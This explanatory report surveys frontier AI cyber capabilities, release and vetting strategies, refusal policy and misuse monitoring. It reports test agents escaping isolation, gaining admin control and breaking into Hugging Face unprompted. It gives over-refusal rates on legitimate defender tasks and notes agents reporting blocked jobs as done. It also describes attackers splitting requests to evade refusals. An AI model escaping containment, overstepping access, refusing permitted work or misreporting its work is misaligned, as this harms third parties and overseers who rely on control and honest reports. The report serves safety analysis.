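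GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. These costs would hardly deter a criminal who got past the safeguards. Even if nine out of ten attempts failed on real networks, each success would cost about $1,700, while ransom demands in the 2025 extortion case mostly started at $75,000.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to conclude that it beats this particular network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were against the same one.

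Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to hack than a well-run company's network. The Institute had turned off the models' safeguards, as a test of ability requires. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, so the models could act conspicuously for 15 hours without anyone stepping in. One of the built-in Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network also offers fewer ways in.

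The most serious limitation was a setup mistake that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. They therefore started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The Institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, and in particular that the models can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. The evidence is good that the attacks were new and that the models needed only a goal. The evidence that they can complete an attack from start to finish is weaker, because they could skip the initial break-in. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

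This gap matters less than it may seem for judging ordinary crime, because intruders such as the ShinyHunters affiliates mostly get in with stolen credentials, and Zero Energy tests the stage after that. A bigger gap is that the test has no defenders, and nobody yet knows how Astra would fare against a security team that locks it out after an hour.

The comparison with April is striking but loose, because the two results come from different companies' models on different networks and the Institute can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. Mythos Preview has not attempted it. A larger budget probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens (the small chunks of text models process) and the Institute had allowed Mythos Preview 100 million. The clearest evidence of progress comes from runs on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July,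 failed every time and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it was able to finish.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview later solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, along with an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute attributes much of the general trend to models getting better at programming and working independently, rather than to training for hacking. Providers therefore have to run cyber tests on every new frontier model, including those built for other purposes.

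### When the test becomes the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to, so the harm came from the models' own conduct rather than from misuse. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but Astra was not.

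According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents broke into Hugging Face because they had to solve a set of hacking exercises and inferred that the company might hold the solutions. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service. They then got into Hugging Face's systems by using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the systems themselves.

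Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They reached credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

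OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another in the same internal service and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking tests but decided not to stop the tests. A week later, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents were getting out again.

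Judging by OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards in its public products would probably have prevented all this. But OpenAI had switched them off, because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. The sensible solution is to remove the model's refusals and keep the other safeguards: strong isolation, and monitors that step in only when an agent leaves the exercise. Isolation makes the measurement less accurate, since the model can't look things up online as a real attacker could.

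OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, better-behaved models and faster incident response. The company now isolates risky tests so that a single breach does not open a path to the internet. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. If that rule had applied on 27 June, it might have stopped the tests eleven days before the agents began the escape that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

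It also built a test based on the incident, placing tempting targets around very hard exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a provider should still contain a model as if it might pursue such targets.

Other testers have had the same problem. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the Institute ran 122 times with access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The Institute's staff noticed on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured the environment, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). When the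 Institute ran Zero Energy in November, it kept internet access off throughout.

### No threshold for fraud

No large lab appears to have an equivalent threshold for fraud. OpenAI's closest category was persuasion, which it removed from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It continued to handle those risks through its usage rules and investigations.

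Fraud fits OpenAI's five conditions poorly because the losses build up over many victims, most of the methods are old, and no single scam does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI checks how its models respond to requests to commit fraud, and reports that Astra handles them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this measures whether the model complies, not how much money it could help a fraudster steal. Measuring that would be harder than building another cyber range, because a test of persuasion needs human subjects and researchers can't ethically defraud them.

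## Decide who gets which capabilities

Once a provider knows what its new model can do, it has to decide who may use it and for what. The provider can seldom tell an extortionist from a hospital's security team by their requests, but it can choose how widely to offer the model and which users get which capabilities.

### Five ways to release a model

The least strict option is general release with refusals and blocking. Anyone can sign up, and the provider relies on the model's training and on classifiers to stop harmful requests. This lets a two-person software firm check its own code for flaws without asking permission. But many security professionals had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some criminals also get through, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did on Anthropic's public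 models. General release is reasonable when a model offers criminals little they can't already get elsewhere.

A provider can also release a model to everyone but block certain kinds of cyber work for the whole public, so it doesn't have to guess whether a particular user is honest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users. Most customers lose little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. But the public model still has the full ability behind its filter, so a criminal who defeats the filter gets all of it. This option fits when ordinary customers rarely need the dangerous functions and the provider has good evidence that its filters work.

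Trusted access reopens that work to people who have shown who they are and why they need it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift in the spring from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Vetting takes staff and time, and a criminal approved by mistake gets exactly the functions the public version lacks. Trusted access makes sense when many legitimate users need those functions and the provider can verify their claims about themselves.

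Releasing a model to only a few partners is stricter still. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so that a small group of organisations could fix flaws before others found them. A provider with fifty partners can know them all and call one when something looks odd. But nearly all defenders go without the model, and the provider learns only about the uses its partners think of. Such a restricted release suits the first months, when nobody knows how people will use the model, but would work poorly as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to its initial group.

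The strictest option is to delay release. Only delay prevents criminals from using the new capabilities through stolen accounts, but it also keeps those capabilities from defenders. The provider loses revenue, and the delay protects people less once a competitor releases something similar. Delay works best when the provider lacks a particular safeguard and has a fair idea of how to build it. Otherwise there is no clear point at which to end the delay, and a small release to partners would at least let defenders get started.

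### How trusted access works

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products. Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program, and the company introduced three tiers in October 2026. The two programmes follow much the same steps.

An administrator applies on behalf of a company, and independent researchers apply for themselves. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities, their planned work and the account they will use, and may ask for information that verifies their identity. For its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks for similar details, plus a formal statement that applicants have the security controls required for their tier. It aims to reply within seven business days.

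An applicant's identity is easier to check than whether they do legitimate security work. A registered security firm with a real director can still be a front, and anyone can write a plausible description of penetration testing. A history of responsibly reported flaws, or an employer who confirms the applicant's job, would be harder to fake.

At OpenAI, the extra abilities stay off by default even after approval, and an administrator chooses which staff and projects get them. A thief who takes over a marketing employee's account therefore doesn't automatically get the hacking tools.

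Each tier of approval unlocks different capabilities. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, including building attacks to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model complied with a set of advanced requests that OpenAI wrote, such as bypassing a login check or linking several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time, and the same model with Blue access complied 2.0% of the time. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, complied 95.0% of the time.

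A criminal who got into Blue by deception would therefore gain much less than one who got into Red, at least for the most aggressive work. These numbers make lighter checks for Blue defensible. OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, and verifies the customer's security setup first. OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use from any other address.

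The provider then needs records of what approved users do. Anthropic therefore requires data retention, and by default its staff must be able to review what the automated checks flag. But organisations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can join with zero data retention until the new customer-controlled storage is ready. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to exempt organisations. As a result, approved users on Bedrock may leave no stored record. Anthropic presumably knows these firms well, but the exemption would also cover anyone who broke into one of their accounts.

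Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI's help page describes no equivalent procedure, though the company controls the approval and could presumably cancel it. Either company can withdraw access only after it notices something wrong, which is another reason to keep records.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Defense, Red Team, Specialized |
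| Individuals | Can apply for Blue only, from age 18 | Can apply for Defense only, on a paid plan |
| What reviewers weigh | Identity, risk, intended use, ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely | Identity, type of work, legal environment, main customers, security controls |
| Strictest tier | OpenAI verifies the security setup | Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government |
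| Account protection | Individuals need hardware security keys from 1 September 2026 | Defense users need phishing-resistant sign-in by 15 December 2026 |
| Data retention | Approval does not bring zero data retention | Anthropic requires retention but exempts some organisations |
| Work for clients | Goes through a separate partner programme | Needs separate approval; customer-facing products cannot apply yet |

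Anthropic explains more about why it might reject an applicant, while OpenAI is more specific about which model each tier unlocks. The biggest practical difference is for people working alone. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.1, whereas OpenAI's Blue relaxes the safeguards on smaller and older models but doesn't help an individual who wants to use Astra.

### Whether vetting keeps criminals out

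There appears to be no direct public evidence that it does. Neither company's programme page shows how many applicants the company rejected or how many approved users it later caught misusing their access.

Anthropic has an equally clean record on Mythos, which is limited to vetted users, and Fable, which anyone can use, so that record isn't evidence that vetting made the difference.

Identity checks are still likely to have some effect. A criminal has to supply a convincing identity and leave a trail that the police could follow, and many will not bother while public and open-weight models are good enough for what they do. A low rate of misuse is therefore hard to interpret, because criminals may be using those models instead.

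Even a good check would let some criminals through. If 5,000 applicants included 50 criminals and reviewers caught nine in ten, five would still be approved. Given what one extortionist did with a public model in 2025, five criminals using a less restricted one could do serious damage.

Criminals can also get access by stealing accounts, and a vetted security researcher's account would be an attractive target. A thief can take over the account at any time after the applicant's one review, so hardware keys and lists of approved network addresses may prevent more crime than a longer application form.

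A provider could test its vetting fairly cheaply by hiring people to apply on behalf of invented companies and counting how many its reviewers approve. It could also publish how many approvals it withdraws each quarter and why. Outsiders would learn more from this than from another description of the process.

### Who goes without, and who decides

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the security industry. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on which models they can get. Large firms have staff to handle applications and security requirements, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither the time nor an employer to vouch for them, even though a flaw in that software could expose thousands of companies.

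OpenAI's main reply is that small organisations can benefit without joining, because it lets approved partners build its cyber models into their security products and managed services. A small hospital, for example, can get some of the protection from a supplier. Anthropic has taken a similar approach, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Public models still do a good deal of defensive work, such as reviewing a user's own code.

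This works decently for the hospital, which mostly wants somebody else to handle its security. But a managed service is little help to the independent researcher, who needs to work with the model directly. It also gives the largest security firms another advantage over their smaller competitors. The individual tiers help, and OpenAI could help more by offering researchers with a good record a way to get access to Astra.

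The privacy objection concerns the information applicants must give the provider. A researcher who investigates a government's spyware may have good reason not to give a company their name, let alone let it keep their prompts. Providers can fairly reply that only people who want the extra abilities have to identify themselves. Anthropic's customer-controlled storage will keep records out of Anthropic's possession, but only for eligible organisations, so it does little for a researcher working alone. A provider could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting identity documents after the check and keeping only the result.

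The complaint that private companies decide who counts as legitimate is harder to answer. Some of their criteria have little to do with whether the applicant is a criminal. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is likely to favour well-known organisations. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Those are reasonable worries about where a dangerous tool might end up, but an honest firm can fail either test through no fault of its own.

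Companies don't decide alone who gets access. The US government intervened when Anthropic released its new models in June, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* records. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time under export controls, then restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. This offers little reassurance to a hospital in Brazil, which now depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company. Somebody has to decide, and the companies know most about their models. They should at least give rejected applicants specific reasons and let someone outside the company hear appeals, which neither programme page offers.

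### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI used nearly all of these options on GPT-6 Astra within about a month. In August it delayed the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days". WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that it had reached ChatGPT by 8 September.

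OpenAI gave a small group of testers capabilities that it withheld from the public. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits.

OpenAI also made the public version harder to misuse. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The company warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

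The order of release probably did little to prevent crime. The gap of at most five days was too short to reveal misuse that takes weeks to show up, and the first users were vetted organisations that were unlikely to misuse the model. Holding back the functions mattered more, because if the filters had failed, an extortionist would have had Astra's full abilities from the first week of public access.

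OpenAI said it would extend advanced access through Daybreak Blue after the first testers, but it has done so only in part. Blue relaxes Astra's safeguards only for users whose organisation also has approval for Red, and for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users must have Red itself. Both models easily broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so OpenAI was right to keep the stricter check, but the defenders who expected access through Blue are still waiting for it.

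OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1. At the end of September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the model was likely to face delays. Versions of GPT-6.1 are now available.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

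Some of the coverage confused the pause on general release with another announcement in the same essay, that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the training delay was not a response to any specific incident. The pause on general release has no fixed end date and will last until the classifiers are good enough.

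The pause follows from how Anthropic sells its models. It can offer Fable to the public only because filters separate it from Mythos. If those filters aren't good enough for a more capable model, anyone who got around them could use the dangerous abilities of a public version. Anthropic would then have to limit the model to vetted users or wait to release it. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

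Tying the pause to a particular safeguard is better than picking an end date, which could arrive before the safeguard is ready. But outsiders need to know what standard the safeguard must meet. If Anthropic published the share of attacks its classifiers must catch and the false positive rate it will accept, outsiders could judge whether it had met that standard before ending the pause.

The commercial cost of pausing a release is hard to estimate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, but Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. Rivals could take its customers during a long pause. Criminals who want a more capable model can also go to those rivals, so the pause mainly prevents Anthropic from adding to the problem.

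### Withholding findings as well as models

A provider may also have to decide whether to publish what its models discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

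The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal. The world is replacing its older cryptographic algorithms with new ones, so it helps to find out now which of the new ones are weak.

By December the companies were more guarded. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses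 posed no immediate threat to the public.

Restricting only the findings or only the models would not be enough. A customer with the same model might rediscover unpublished findings, and anyone who can follow the mathematics can use a published attack. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a provider can cancel a customer's account. There is a good case for keeping an attack secret while people still use the weak algorithm, particularly as replacing an algorithm can take years.

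The case against secrecy is that others may find the same weakness and keep quiet about it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking the claim that there is no immediate threat. The companies could name the affected algorithms without describing the attacks, so people know what to replace, though even that would tell other researchers where to look.

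## Draw the line between permitted and refused requests

Most people who use a frontier model never apply for special access. The provider has to decide in advance which of their requests the model will answer, then train the model to apply that decision to users whose purposes it can't check.

### From a written rule to a refusal

Developers first draw this line in a usage policy, the rules that customers accept when they sign up. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to look for or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, to create malware, or to produce phishing material, including websites that imitate real ones. Anthropic (2025) added the section on network break-ins in a revision that year, in response to the growing abilities of agents. The section exempts security work that is on the user's own systems, authorised by the system's owner, or part of a bug bounty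 programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

A rule like this is too general to train a model on. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers usually write a much more detailed policy, then use people and other models to produce example requests from it, labelled by whether the model should refuse. The hardest examples to label are pairs that look alike but should get different answers. Linder and colleagues had security experts collect such pairs, and revised their criteria whenever they couldn't use them to tell a pair apart.

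Developers use the labelled examples for refusal training. They may also use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. When tests find harmful answers, Anthropic's policy staff can ask the training team to change how the reward model scores such answers.

The model can also give a safe partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part of the request. Someone who asks for a working attack on a software flaw could instead get an explanation of the flaw, a way to check whether their own system has it, and the fix. Developers can encourage such answers by giving no reward to answers that cross the line and rewarding all others according to how much they help, so that a bare refusal earns little.

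To see whether the training worked, developers need to measure both harmful compliance (how often the model helps when it should refuse) and over-refusal (how often it refuses when it should help). A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure but would be useless. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, so better training can reduce both errors at once.

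### Four questions about a request

Four questions decide most dual-use cyber requests:

- Has the target's owner authorised the work?
- How directly could the output cause harm?
- How severe would the harm be?
- How easily could the person get the same help elsewhere?

Linder and colleagues use close equivalents of the last three. They leave out authorisation because they judge a request's technical content and disregard what the person says about it. They also consider how much the answer would improve somebody's security and how often legitimate users ask for such things, both of which can favour answering.

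They show how this works with two nearly identical requests about making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a particular brand of network device. MITRE ATT&CK puts both under the same technique. But the experts judged the Windows request low-risk, common among legitimate users and within the abilities of someone fairly new to security. They rated the other medium-risk, uncommon and expert-level. A provider that refused requests by ATT&CK category would have to treat the two alike, which would probably frustrate many Windows administrators.

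The four questions give quite different results for the three requests below.

| | Repairing one's own code | Testing a third party's network | Building a page that collects other people's passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user normally owns the code | The owner may have agreed, but the model can't confirm it | The people who would lose their passwords have not agreed |
| Directness | Low, since the output is a repair | High if the model carries out the attack, lower if it explains a method | High, since the page is ready to use |
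| Severity | Low | Up to the loss of everything on the network | Stolen accounts and money, for every visitor deceived |
| Available elsewhere | Mostly | General advice is, a tailored attack usually isn't | Often, but this doesn't outweigh the other answers |
| Sensible default | Help fully | Help with planning, reading results and repairs | Refuse, and offer help with recognising and reporting such pages |

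Even the first request carries some risk, because finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and the code may belong to someone else. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still lets everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code. OpenAI draws a similar line with the public version of Astra, which reviews code but won't write exploits. This line is reasonable because far more defenders need to repair a flaw than need an exploit to prove it is real.

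The public model may refuse the second request even when the policy permits it. An authorised penetration tester breaks none of Anthropic's rules, but if the model helped one, it would have to give the same help to anyone who claimed to be one. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't in itself mean they have violated the policy. Testers who need more help can apply for the exemptions that providers give to vetted users.

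Password pages are harder to judge than they look, because every online shop has a page that collects other people's passwords. The page becomes criminal when it is passed off as someone else's, or when the passwords go to someone who shouldn't have them. Companies also send their own staff imitation phishing messages as training. Anthropic's policy exempts authorised testing in its section on network break-ins, but it bans phishing pages in its section on fraud, which has no such exemption. A security trainer could reasonably read the policy either way. Anthropic should settle this in the text, or the people who write training examples will have to guess.

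### Nine refusals out of ten

In an Iranian case described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attacker used free accounts registered to 16 separate organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the attacker divided the work into parts that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

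The attacker still got a lot from Claude, including fake login windows and a program that recorded victims' keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic found that the attacker used Claude to build and test these tools but not to run live operations.

A model that refuses nine out of ten malicious requests can still help a persistent attacker, who needs only one success for each part of a project. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a close copy of it, and the provider may close the account. The figure also covers only openly malicious requests, which are the easiest to recognise. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for work divided into parts, which would be more informative.

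Other cases in the same report follow this pattern. Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units when they openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped with much of their surveillance software. In a Chinese case, it correctly refused to produce a report for suppressing dissent, then complied when the user tried again. The second failure should be easier to fix, because the refused request was already in the conversation. Developers can train on conversations in which a user returns with a softened version of a request the model has just refused.

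This fix is harder to apply when someone divides a harmful task into separate requests. The code for a login form can be the same whether the passwords go to a legitimate site or a criminal, and a model that refused to write login forms would be no use to web developers.

### Why one conversation can't settle intent

A model can usually judge a request only by the user's words, which the user can easily change. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two versions of a request that differed only in the introduction. Both versions asked for the same actions, which included collecting files from a company's cloud storage that were likely to contain passwords and erasing the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

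Claims of permission are no more reliable. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these claims from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so most of the difference came from the claims. The models may have learned that people trying to get around safeguards often say they have permission.

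A claim of permission is only weak grounds for suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help testing a network, and ten of them are criminals. If 60% of the honest people and 90% of the criminals say they have permission, 594 honest people and nine criminals will make the claim. About 1.5% of the people making the claim are therefore criminals, compared with 1% of the whole group. This is no reason to trust the claim, but it hardly justifies refusing these requests nearly twice as often.

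Trusting a user's claim of authorisation is no better, because a criminal can type the same sentence as an honest tester, and training cannot teach a model to tell them apart by that sentence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model, and listed this among the new model's weaknesses.

An admission of bad intent is more informative, because few honest people pretend to be extortionists. Anthropic therefore prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from vetted users. This rule catches careless criminals, but to catch the others, the provider needs information from outside the conversation. For example, in-house teams applying to use Anthropic's less restricted models for network testing must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The provider can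 also link one person's sessions and accounts, which may reveal a project that no single conversation shows.

### Whether refusals mostly hurt defenders

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can use a model without safeguards or trick one that has them, while a company's security staff generally have to use the approved product with its safeguards intact. Defenders also have less time to reword a refused request when someone is already inside their network. An automated defensive agent might not reword it at all, and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

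The competition data show that over-refusal can be a serious problem. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and the rates were highest for some of the most useful work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

These figures are a poor guide to how often today's models refuse, because they come from models released in 2024 and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though that test covered much more than cybersecurity. Classifiers outside the model also block requests. Anthropic still lets those on Fable 5.1 block some harmless cyber work as a safety margin, although they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's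 did at launch.

But the problem hasn't gone away. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed refusals of this kind for its choice of tools. Providers should test each new model on a set of real requests from defenders, like the one from the competition, and publish the refusal rate for each task next to the rate of harmful compliance.

The main reply to the argument is that many criminals evidently prefer the leading models to the unrestricted ones. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and tried more than a dozen routes without success. Others steal access to Claude from paying customers. These criminals must expect Claude to do something for them that a freely downloadable model can't. Refusals make Claude less useful to them, even if the only effect is that an attacker has to split a job into small pieces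 and combine the results by hand.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders need offensive agents of their own because attackers can already use models that don't refuse. It proposes confining these agents to audited test networks and using what they learn there to train agents that can only defend. Defenders would gain the knowledge without everyone getting the same tools, so public models could keep refusing to help with attacks.

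The argument is strongest for tasks such as making a server harder to attack, where a refusal significantly harms the defender but barely hinders a criminal. It is much weaker for requests to produce a working attack on somebody else's network. A provider should therefore train its public model to answer nearly all requests of the first kind, and accept that it will refuse some legitimate requests of the second.

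## Monitor live use

Even a well-trained model will help some criminals, particularly those who divide a job into harmless-looking parts. Providers therefore run separate monitors that check conversations as they happen. A monitor doesn't have to serve the user, so a provider can train it for a single task, retrain it when criminals change their methods, and make it stricter without changing how the main model answers.

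### From request to intervention

The simplest monitors read only the user's request or only the model's answer. An exchange classifier reads the two together, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless on its own. When the model works as an agent, a monitor can also read the model's written reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. Probes read the model's activations instead of the text.

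The provider also has to choose when to score a conversation. Checking the request can stop a harmful answer before it begins, but some requests only look harmful once the model starts to answer. A check on the finished answer can consider all of it, but the user will have already read it or had to wait for it. Anthropic's exchange classifier therefore scores the request first, then the answer in batches as the model writes it. When the model is acting as an agent, the provider needs the score before the next command runs, because it can't undo a data theft.

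After an alert, the provider can block the answer. This stops the harm if the alert is right, but an honest customer loses their work if the alert is wrong. The provider can instead steer the model towards a safe partial answer and let the conversation continue, or hand the conversation to a weaker model, which can still help an honest customer with most things but is less useful to a criminal.

Human reviewers can weigh evidence that a monitor misses, but they may take hours, so they are better suited to deciding what to do about an account than to stopping an attack in progress. They can also review only stored conversations. The mildest response to an alert is to send the conversation to a second, more accurate monitor, which the user may never notice. Providers can tolerate more false alerts when the response is milder, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for a second check and a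 much higher one for blocking.

### Text classifiers

Providers need at least two numbers to describe a monitor's accuracy:

- Recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases
- False positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Most monitors produce a score, and the provider flags everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

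A provider can classify text by giving a general-purpose language model the conversation and the written policy and asking whether the conversation violates the policy, or by training a smaller model for the task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first trained system. The company wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content, used them to generate many example conversations, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

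A provider that revises its policy can't assume that new instructions will change what a trained classifier flags. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained a classifier to recognise cyber harm, then showed it similar conversations and asked it whether the user was French. It kept flagging the cyber harm. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed the problem. Training on cyber harm also improved the detection of dangerous actions by agents, by 75% as much as training directly on such actions.

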